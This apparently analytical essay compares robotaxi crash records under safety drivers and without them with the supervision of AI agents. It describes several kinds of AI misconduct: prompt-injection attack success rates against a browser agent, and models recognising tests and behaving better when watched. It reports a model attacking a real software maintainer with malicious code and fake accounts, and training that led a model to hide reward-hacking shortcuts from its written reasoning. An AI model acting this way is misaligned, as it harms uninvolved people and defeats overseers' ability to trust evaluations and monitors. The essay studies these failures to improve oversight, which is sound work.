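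The driverless record can be roughly compared with Waymo's earlier replay study, which combined real and simulated contacts and counted 16 rear-end contacts and 15 angled ones (collisions with crossing or turning traffic). In the driverless record, 88 injury crashes are front-to-rear and only 15 happened at intersections. Waymo's software may have become much better at intersections since 2020, and the replay also counted contacts that injured nobody, so the comparison can't establish how accurate the replay was.

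### Comparing supervised and driverless crash rates

Ideally, an assessor would compare a system's crash rates with and without a safety driver in the same place, but public data rarely allow this. The IIHS study found 89 Waymo crashes that a person would probably have reported, 64 in driverless cars and 25 in cars with a safety driver. But Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for the supervised cars.

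California did collect supervised mileage, which let *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* compare both kinds of driving in San Francisco. The two Cruise rows are for rides it gave free and rides it charged for:

| Driving in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised test cars, all companies | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
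| Waymo, driverless | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, free rides | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 |
| Uber, human drivers | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |

Waymo's 14 crashes are too few to show whether its driverless cars crashed more or less often than the supervised group. Allowing for chance, their true rate could be from about 8 to 24 crashes per million miles. Cruise's rate is about four times the supervised rate, a difference that chance can't explain. But the supervised rate pools Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Lyft, so it can't show whether Cruise's cars crashed more after the drivers left or already had a higher crash rate with drivers aboard.

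These rates also show that California's mileage minimum provides little evidence about safety. Over 50,000 miles, a fleet with Cruise's rate would average about three crashes, and one with Waymo's rate would average 0.7. If the DMV required zero crashes over that distance, it would stop the Cruise-like fleet 95% of the time, but it would also stop the Waymo-like fleet about half the time.

Location can change a crash rate as much as removing the safety driver does. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A company that tested with safety drivers in Phoenix and then went driverless in San Francisco might see its crash rate triple even if its cars drove just as well. Time of day matters too. In the San Francisco study, the driverless cars worked more at night, when the streets were emptier, which probably lowered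 their crash rate.

The software also changes over time. The supervised miles in the table date from December 2019 to November 2022, and most of the driverless miles came later. Better software in the later period could hide any harm from removing the driver.

Reporting rules are an easy confounder to overlook. In 26 of the 145 supervised crashes, the driver had switched off the software just before impact. Excluding those crashes would have lowered the supervised rate from 15.7 to 12.9. NHTSA counts a crash if the software was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Tesla uses five seconds in its public statistics for Full Self-Driving, which customers supervise themselves. Senator Markey's office (2026) complained about this in a letter to the regulator. If a driver switches off the software six seconds before a crash, Tesla's count excludes the crash, even though the software may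 have caused the danger.

NHTSA also raised its reporting threshold in June 2025. Since most earlier reports described minor incidents, a company's count could have fallen sharply that summer with no change in its driving. The human crash rate used for comparison is just as uncertain. Cruise once claimed 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, using a human rate of one crash per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million miles. That is four times the rate in Uber's own reports.

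### Cruise: what the car did after the crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors eventually stopped funding the service. Teoh and colleagues identify this crash and Uber's fatal crash in Tempe as the two that were enough to shut down self-driving programmes.

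A safety driver might not have avoided the first impact, because the woman landed in front of the car with almost no warning. But a safety driver would very likely have prevented the dragging, because a person who had just seen someone disappear under the bumper would have been unlikely to drive on.

A safety driver would also have hidden the fault. After a collision in supervised testing, the driver takes control, so testers never see what the software would do next. Millions of supervised miles could pass without one example. A replay like Waymo's wouldn't have found the fault either, because it leaves out what happens after the first impact. This harm belongs to the last term of the harm-rate equation, which covers situations that supervised operation never reaches. A developer could have looked for the fault by staging collisions with dummies on a test track and running simulations that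 continue past the impact.

### Waymo in the dark

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that they may proceed. So many cars sent requests at once that the responses were delayed, and the company paused its service.

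If each car had still had a safety driver, the driver of a hesitating car would have taken the wheel and driven through within seconds. The log would have shown a cluster of harmless takeovers, which an engineer might have attributed to cautious software.

After the safety drivers were removed, cars had to share human helpers instead of each having its own. Suppose each of 500 cars needs a minute of help once every ten hours. That adds up to 50 minutes of work an hour, which one person can just about manage. If every car starts needing help every five minutes, the same fleet needs 100 people. No single car is driving dangerously, and a test of ten cars might not reveal the problem, because they would keep only two people busy. Logs from the supervised period can still help if the company records how often cars got stuck and whether they got stuck at the same time.

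Senator Markey's office cites an April 2026 report that five Waymos blocked emergency crews during a shooting, and objects that federal crash data exclude such incidents. California's new rules do require companies to report immobilised vehicles. When officials declare an emergency zone, companies must also direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.

### Waymo and the school buses

In autumn 2025 Waymo cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses with their stop arms out, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The Austin school district counted at least 19 cases that school year. In December Waymo issued a software recall covering about 3,000 cars, and the district reported further violations after the update.

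A safety driver would probably have prevented most of these violations, since nearly every American driver knows the rule. The company might then have missed the fault, depending on how it reviewed the takeovers. A replay that checks only whether the car would have hit anyone would mark most of them as harmless, because usually no child is in the road. Reviewers would find the fault only if they also checked for broken traffic rules. Waymo's 2020 method includes such a check, so either the tests didn't cover these situations well enough or the software got worse afterward.

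Nobody was hurt in the Austin cases, so they add nothing to Waymo's crash rate, even though the risk is serious. A rate of injuries per million miles mostly reflects ordinary traffic, so it can be very low even if the car mishandles one rare situation. The driverless record therefore needs a separate count of dangerous rule-breaking, by type of situation.

### Tesla's first months, with monitors

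Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat as a safety monitor. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) reports 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. According to Tesla's own safety reports, the average American driver goes about four times as far, 229,000 miles, between minor collisions.

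That comparison is too harsh. In two of the 14 crashes, cars backed into objects at 1 and 2 mph, and in another, a bus and a stationary Tesla collided. Few human drivers would have reported these. The mileage is also an estimate based on paid trips, so it may leave out miles that the cars drove empty. On the other hand, the monitors may have prevented other crashes. Tesla also first classed one of the 14, a July 2025 crash, as property damage only and later added that someone had gone to hospital.

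Tesla withheld descriptions of these crashes for months as confidential business information, so nobody outside the company could judge how bad they were until it released them. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, two of the crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help, and the remote operator drove the car up a kerb and into a metal fence. In January 2026, another operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

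### "Zero notable incidents"

Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Six months later, its AI chief told investors that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*).

Taken at face value, zero incidents in 380,000 miles gives an upper bound of one per 127,000 miles. To show that its cars crash no more often than Tesla's average driver, who has one minor collision per 229,000 miles, the company would have needed about 687,000 miles without a crash. The claim would therefore have been too weak to show this even if "notable" had meant every crash.

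*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog very critical of Tesla, counts three driverless crashes a month in the federal filings from May to July. That makes six by the end of June, before the investor call. If all six fell within the 380,000 miles, the rate was about one per 63,000 miles, close to the rate with monitors.

Tesla may have meant that none of these crashes was serious, which could well be true. But the more serious an incident has to be to count, the weaker its absence is as evidence of safety. By Waymo's benchmarks for Austin, an average human driver would have a 94% chance of covering 380,000 miles without a crash that seriously injures or kills someone, and a 29% chance of covering them without any injury crash. "Zero notable incidents" is therefore roughly what one would expect from an average driver, and perhaps from a worse one.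 A company that wants credit for such a claim should define "notable" before the driving starts.

That definition can be hard to apply, as a later filing shows. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from Dallas in September 2026, in which a driverless Tesla hit a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger said they had sought medical care. The federal category is "minor with hospitalization". Someone who read only the category would probably call the event notable, but might not after reading the description.

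### Tesla's record since July

Driverless crashes rose to nine in August and six in September, for a total of 24. Motorhead presents this as a decline in safety, but Tesla was also driving far more. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) puts the driverless total at nearly 3.2 million kilometres, or 2 million miles, by the end of September, about eight times the figure a quarter earlier. That works out to roughly 24 crashes per million miles up to June and ten per million from July to September. The early rate is based on only six crashes, but the data don't suggest that each mile became more dangerous.

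Over the whole period, the driverless rate is about 12 per million miles, compared with 17.5 during the first months with monitors. The difference doesn't show that removing the monitors made the cars safer. Even if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large in Tesla's favour about one time in six, and Tesla also changed its software and added cities.

How Tesla compares with human drivers depends on what share of the 24 crashes a human driver would have reported. If the share was 22%, as in the IIHS study, Tesla's rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, below the study's human rate of 4.06. If it was 100%, Tesla's rate would be three times the human rate. The share is probably above 22%, because NHTSA had stopped requiring reports of many trivial contacts by the time Tesla's service began. To find the share, someone would have to read and code the crash descriptions,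 as Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo.

The word "unsupervised" also needs scrutiny, because remote operators sometimes drive Tesla's cars. Motorhead found five crashes with a remote operator driving, three of them after Tesla began removing the monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took control. Waymo's remote staff give the car information and leave the driving to the software. Motorhead found no crash with a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

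Tesla's remote operators are supervisors who step in late, and they can crash a stuck car as well as rescue it. To measure how well the software drives, an assessor should exclude the crashes operators cause and count how often the car needed rescuing. The assessor should include those crashes when judging the service passengers use, because the remote operators are still part of it.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla started carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, and by the next day NHTSA was evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*). In October NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that the petition concerns 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes. The petition is based on three video links, and NHTSA has not yet decided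 whether to investigate further.

Cybercabs had been in eight crashes by mid-November, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, while the two that caused injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver on board. Tesla probably gave the test drivers the harder and faster driving, so comparing the two groups directly would make the Cybercab look misleadingly more dangerous with a driver than without one.

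## AI models and agents: limited access, approval prompts and awareness of being watched

AI developers use the same two controls as robotaxi companies. They limit who gets a model, and they have people approve or watch what an agent does. The resulting records have the same weaknesses as a safety driver's log. The model may also notice the supervision and act differently because of it, a problem that car logs mostly don't have.

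### From GPT-2 to partner-only releases

OpenAI ran the first well-known staged release of a language model in 2019. GPT-2 wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. So in February OpenAI published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

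OpenAI released the model in stages to give itself time to look for misuse and researchers time to study the text. When OpenAI published the full model, it reported finding no strong evidence of misuse so far. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output.

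Each of these stages gave everyone a different model, so the months without reported problems were evidence only about weaker models than the one OpenAI was about to publish. Because people could download and keep each version, OpenAI also couldn't see most of the use or withdraw a version that caused problems.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and let approved customers use it over the internet. In 2022, OpenAI wrote that it had mainly expected people to misuse the model for influence campaigns, but that the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. Limited access can reveal harms like these that nobody had thought to test for.

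Some releases in 2026 restricted access based on who the user was. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who used it to find security flaws in important software. OpenAI lets users who verify their identity do more security work with its models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists "trusted access" as a mitigation, alongside training and monitoring after launch. That classification seems right, because restricting a model to vetted defenders keeps it away from attackers. For the same reason, records of its use can't show what attackers would do with it.

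A company's own use of a model can be a more informative stage. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before staff could use Mythos Preview widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges that the most concerning behaviours emerged only in the monitored internal use that followed. A 24-hour review is too short to cover a task that runs for several days. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers usually arrive shortly before public release, too late to see this stage.

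Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses such a record in a formal argument. It claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful aims that nobody has detected, unlikely in the current ones. Because this reuses a record after an update, the claim is only as strong as the reasons to think that the new model is no worse. The report lists as a limitation that relevant traits may change suddenly as models grow.

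### A browser agent with published failure rates

In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude for Chrome to 1,000 paying subscribers. This agent reads web pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms in the user's browser. The main danger was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from the user.

Anthropic's announcement, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, gave the results of 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero. The agent also asked for permission before risky steps such as purchases.

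A published failure rate of 11.2% is a good reason to keep a pilot small. But the rate came from staged attacks before the pilot, and the pilot, with 1,000 users, was too small to measure real harm. Suppose one web page in 100,000 contains an attack, each user's agent reads 1,000 pages a month, and 11.2% of attacks succeed. The 1,000 users would suffer about one successful attack a month, which the victim might not notice, while a million users would suffer about 1,100. The pilot was better suited to finding out which sites people visit, what they ask for and what new kinds of attack appear.

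Later figures also came from staged attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested three newer Claude models in auto mode, in which software checks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the models. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4%. However, the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times. If repeats of the same scenario tend to end the same way, the scenarios are the real trials and the bound is about 4%. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model, so the result is weaker evidence about an attacker who targets the new ones.

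### More auto-approval, more interruptions

In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people supervise Claude Code. By default, the agent asked for approval before each command or file change, but users could let it proceed without asking. New users let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

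Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent live and stepping in when something needs correcting.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favorable account of the same data, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The study, as reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), adds that some users may simply be changing a default setting they never liked.

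Complacency would also produce more auto-approval. It seems harder to reconcile with more interruptions, but the interruption rate depends on how much the agent does in a turn. Suppose a new user's turns contain five actions and an experienced user's contain 20. The new user then interrupts once per 100 actions and the experienced user about 0.45 times, a drop of more than half. New users can also stop an action by refusing it at the approval prompt, which isn't counted as an interruption. And experienced users may set harder tasks, which give them more errors to catch.

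Anthropic's internal figures are somewhat better evidence that people have not become complacent. Between August and December 2025, its staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If people had merely stopped paying attention, success would probably not have risen so much. But a task can succeed and still include a hazardous error. An agent might fix a bug but also publish a password, for example.

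Independent data suggest that interruptions are a small part of supervision. *SWE-chat* (2026) studied sessions from real users of coding agents. In Claude Code, users interrupted 3.5–5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. However, they objected to the agent's response after about 46% of prompts. Most correction therefore happened after the agent had finished a turn, which is soon enough to fix clumsy code but too late to stop the agent from deleting a database.

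Distinguishing active monitoring from complacency requires measuring the share of errors that users catch. With users' consent, Anthropic could plant the same noticeable but harmless errors in the sessions of new and experienced users. If experienced users monitor actively, they should stop at least as large a share of the errors as new users, and soon after each one appears. Complacent users would stop fewer, or stop them late. Reviewers could also check a random sample of uninterrupted sessions for errors that the user should have stopped.

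*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding also agreed more strongly that they approved code they didn't fully understand. These are self-reports, and the correlation doesn't show which came first. The survey also asked what would make developers grant an agent more autonomy, and 59% of the answers mentioned limits on what it could do, a clear view of its actions or a way to undo them.

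### What an approval rate of 97% hides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The approval rate alone can't show that nobody reads the prompts. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9% of prompts.

Anthropic paid for a test in which an outside research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). They caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

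That decline resembles the one in the complacency experiments, but part of it could arise because testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones do. The overall catch rate may also underestimate the rate in real work, since the testers had no code of their own at risk and an engineer with a live database may read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and real errors are often less obvious than the planted commands. Even if engineers on real projects caught errors at three times the testers' rate, they would still approve most of them.

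At a catch rate of 13.6%, approvers miss about 86% of hazardous errors. The harm rate under manual approval would then be close to the rate without approval, so the record would be a fairly good guide to unsupervised use, but only because the supervision caught so few errors. A reviewer who trusted the label "approval of every action" would give the approvers too much credit for preventing harm.

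The label was often wrong anyway, because in June 2026 about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. A developer who wants to use such a record should log which setting was active for each action.

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, an AI model that checks risky actions before they run. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands. Testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so adding them as a second check after the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116.

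The classifier did less well on real errors. In Anthropic's earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The sample also excludes errors that nobody noticed, because all 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of important infrastructure.

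Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, so the comparison using planted commands is fairer.

Anthropic rolled out the new tier in stages. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as an optional preview for one group of business customers. In August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on most paid plans, while large organisations got more time to decide. This order let Anthropic run the test with planted commands before moving most users to the new tier.

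The coding tool Cursor has made a similar change. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that only about 7% of chats now interrupt the user. People who see fewer prompts may read each one more carefully, but they may also assume that the classifier has caught everything. Either way, human refusals become too rare to be a useful measure of the agent's errors, so the developer also has to log the classifier's blocks as interventions and check a sample of the actions it allowed.

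### What corrected sessions say about working alone

If a user stops an agent that is editing the wrong file, and the agent then finishes the job, the log doesn't show whether the agent would have recovered by itself. The same is true of a safety driver's takeover.

How much this matters depends on how many interventions saved the task. Anthropic's staff later averaged 3.3 interventions per session. If each intervention had a 1% chance of saving the task, about 3% of successful sessions with that many interventions would have failed without the user. At 10%, the share would be about 29%, and at 50%, about 90%. The published averages are consistent with all three figures.

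Corrections can also improve the steps that follow, because models make more mistakes when their earlier ones are still in the conversation, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. An error rate per step measured in corrected sessions therefore underestimates the rate for an agent working alone. This is in addition to the usual compounding of errors over a long task.

Most current agents reason before they answer, and models that did so didn't show the effect on that experiment's simple sums. But an agent that works for hours periodically compresses its history into a summary and continues from that, so a mistaken belief in the summary can affect everything that comes later.

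In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access. The model attacked a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press for the code's approval. In its summary, the model called real people "personas". AISI reports that no harm resulted.

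Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They replaced the misleading words in the summary and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 runs. The longer it worked, the more likely it was to answer that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this.

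Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it finish the task, which is a different fault from losing track of a sum. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, a corrected history kept accuracy high, but here correcting the history often didn't change the agent's behaviour. A supervised log should therefore record both each intervention and whether the agent stayed corrected afterwards.

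### Why awareness of a test is a different problem

A safety driver changes the consequences of a car's errors, but usually not which errors the driving software makes. A language model, however, works from text, which may reveal that a test is under way, for example because the scenario is too neat. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) treats a model's adapting its behaviour to such clues as part of evaluation awareness. If a model does this, supervision can change its rate of hazardous errors.

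Suppose an agent makes two hazardous errors per 10,000 actions when it expects someone to check its work and 20 when it doesn't. Even if the developer knows the exact catch rate and replays every intervention perfectly, the corrected estimate is still two, and more supervised exposure only makes the developer more confident in it. The methods for correcting a safety driver's record can't recover the higher rate, because the additional errors never happened under supervision.

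Researchers have measured this awareness both by examining models' internal activity and by asking models directly. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers called linear probes on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. The probes could separate test prompts from real ones, so the relevant information was present in the model whether or not it appeared in the model's output. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to tell test transcripts from real ones. It scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

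A third measure is how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of transcripts in one set of automated tests, according to Anthropic's 2025 system card. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of American models within months. In another 2026 study, UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked.

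These rates depend on how researchers measure awareness, so they aren't interchangeable. In a later AISI test, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs, but identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when researchers asked afterwards. The 2% may be too low because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, while the 45% may be too high because the question can prompt a suspicion the model didn't have while working.

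### Did the newer models improve or notice?

AISI ran that later test to find out whether the July incident was a one-off. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column gives the main reason models stated for not doing so.

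| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
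| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros in the table mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no workable way to attack, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go further. Opus 5.5 mostly gave reasons that would still apply if the attack were easy.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, which may be because they were better aligned or because they noticed the test. Their stated reasons support better alignment, and Anthropic also found less harmful behaviour from Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 when it replicated its own earlier incidents. However, the later models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, and a model that suspects one generally doesn't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the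 drop to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

Suppose the second reading is right, and Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it notices a test but attacks 60% of the time when it doesn't, as Mythos 5 did overall. It would then have to notice the test in 99.5% of runs to end up with an attack rate of 0.3%. If it voiced a suspicion in clearly fewer runs than that, the rest of the drop would have to come from real improvement or from noticing without writing it down. A mixture of both readings seems most likely, but the test can't measure how much each contributed.

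One could look only at the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion. If that were half of Opus 5.5's 300 runs, 150 clean runs would remain, for an upper bound of about 2%, far below 60%. But this calculation assumes that the model suspected nothing whenever it said nothing about it, and it treats the 150 runs as independent although they share scenarios.

A better test is to change a model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic tried this with Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal activity associated with recognising a test. Bad behaviour increased in some cases, though generally to no more than the level of earlier models. This suggests that awareness had improved the test results, but that some of the improvement over earlier models was real. The method depends on finding the right internal activity and suppressing it without disturbing anything else.

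Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might be more careful on the real internet, in which case the 32% figure is too high. But a model can wrongly believe that its environment is simulated, as Mythos 5 did in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine of 43 runs in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations. OpenAI found that its models said they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, although the work was real.

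Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that its targets are simulated. An assessor should be more sceptical of good behaviour from a model that suspected a test, because the behaviour may not continue in ordinary use.

Asking a model what it would do is no substitute for observing what it does. In the replayed incident, six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack even though, when asked separately about the same situations, they answered that it would harm real people. Interviews alone would have wrongly reassured an assessor.

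### When the written record improves more than the conduct

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and supervisors read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that made this record less reliable. Google penalises models for using shortcuts to get a good grade instead of doing the task as intended. In this run, it accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning as well.

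Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If both percentages are shares of all shortcuts taken, then of every 100 shortcuts before the change, the model mentioned about 89 and left out 11. Afterwards it mentioned about 35 and left out 20, so the total fell by about 46%. A supervisor who relied on the model's reasoning would have seen a fall of 61% and missed the near doubling of unmentioned shortcuts.

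The GPT-4o update had the same problem, because training had rewarded the user ratings that the test then measured. Google's training discouraged the words that supervisors look for, so a drop in those words no longer meant an equal drop in shortcuts. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

An agent's reasoning can mislead its supervisor. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed one of Mythos 5's earlier incidents because the model had reasoned that its actions were acceptable. Anthropic's auto mode classifier avoids part of this problem by reading the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Reviewers building a supervised record can similarly judge what the agent did before they read its reasoning. The developer can then measure what share of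 the agent's shortcuts its reasoning left out, and check whether that share changes between versions.

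## Designing the step from supervised to unsupervised operation

Before removing the supervisor, a developer needs to know how the system behaves alone, but the only sure way to find out is to remove the supervisor. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) calls this a cyclic dependency, because uncertainty about a self-driving car's safety is the reason not to deploy it, and only deployment at scale can resolve that uncertainty.

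Even a very large test programme can miss rare dangerous events. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer with 10 million miles of road tests, 100 million miles of recorded data and 10 billion simulated miles. Suppose there are 100 kinds of dangerous event, each of which happens once in 100 million miles. About 37 kinds won't appear in the recorded data at all, and together those 37 happen once every 2.7 million miles. The developer could complete all this testing, see no failures, and still be badly wrong about how often the car will kill someone.

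One approach is to deploy cars on a reasonable expectation of safety and treat the remaining uncertainty as a debt. Before deployment, the developer does as much analysis, simulation and testing as is practicable and follows established engineering standards. It then monitors the cars in use and fixes the causes of near misses without waiting for crashes. A strong safety culture is supposed to make sure the developer follows through.

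Learning from near misses works if they are much more common than crashes and have the same causes. If a fault produces 100 near misses for every crash, engineers will usually get many warnings before anyone is hurt. But Cruise had no series of similar, milder incidents to learn from before its car dragged a woman along the road. Someone also has to review the warnings, and Uber rarely watched its driver videos. Whether a company reviews them depends partly on its safety culture, which is far harder for an outsider to check than test mileage.

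Koopman and Wagner also accept that even a small pilot requires a prior decision that the car is safe enough for a pilot. Starting small therefore reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it. Confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage completed without incident justifies the next, has the same problem because no earlier stage can justify the first.

The problem is easier when mistakes can be corrected before they do much harm. If an agent enters the wrong delivery address, someone can fix it before the parcel leaves. For actions like this, the developer can accept the risk of misjudging the agent, provided that it has limited the total harm and will quickly find out if it was wrong.

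### The randomised-withdrawal trial

Medical researchers face a similar question when they test whether patients who are doing well on a drug still need it. In one trial design, everyone first takes the drug openly for several weeks. According to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, researchers then randomly assign the patients whose pain has fallen enough, by 30% for example, to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. Neither the patients nor the researchers know who has switched. If the drug was working, the benefit should last in patients who stay on it and fade in those who switch.

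*Continuing efficacy of milnacipran following long-term treatment in fibromyalgia* reports a trial of this kind with 151 patients who had responded to the drug. Of the 100 who stayed on it, 75% completed the trial, compared with 61% of the 51 who switched. Most of those who left had worsening symptoms as their reason. The trial's main measure was loss of response rather than completion, and with groups this small, chance could explain the gap in completion.

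For an AI agent, live approval takes the place of the drug. The developer picks reversible tasks that the agent handles well under approval and randomly selects some to run without it. Someone reviews those tasks afterwards, soon enough to undo any damage, while the rest keep live approval. If the tasks run without approval produce more harm, the difference is the harm that approval had been preventing.

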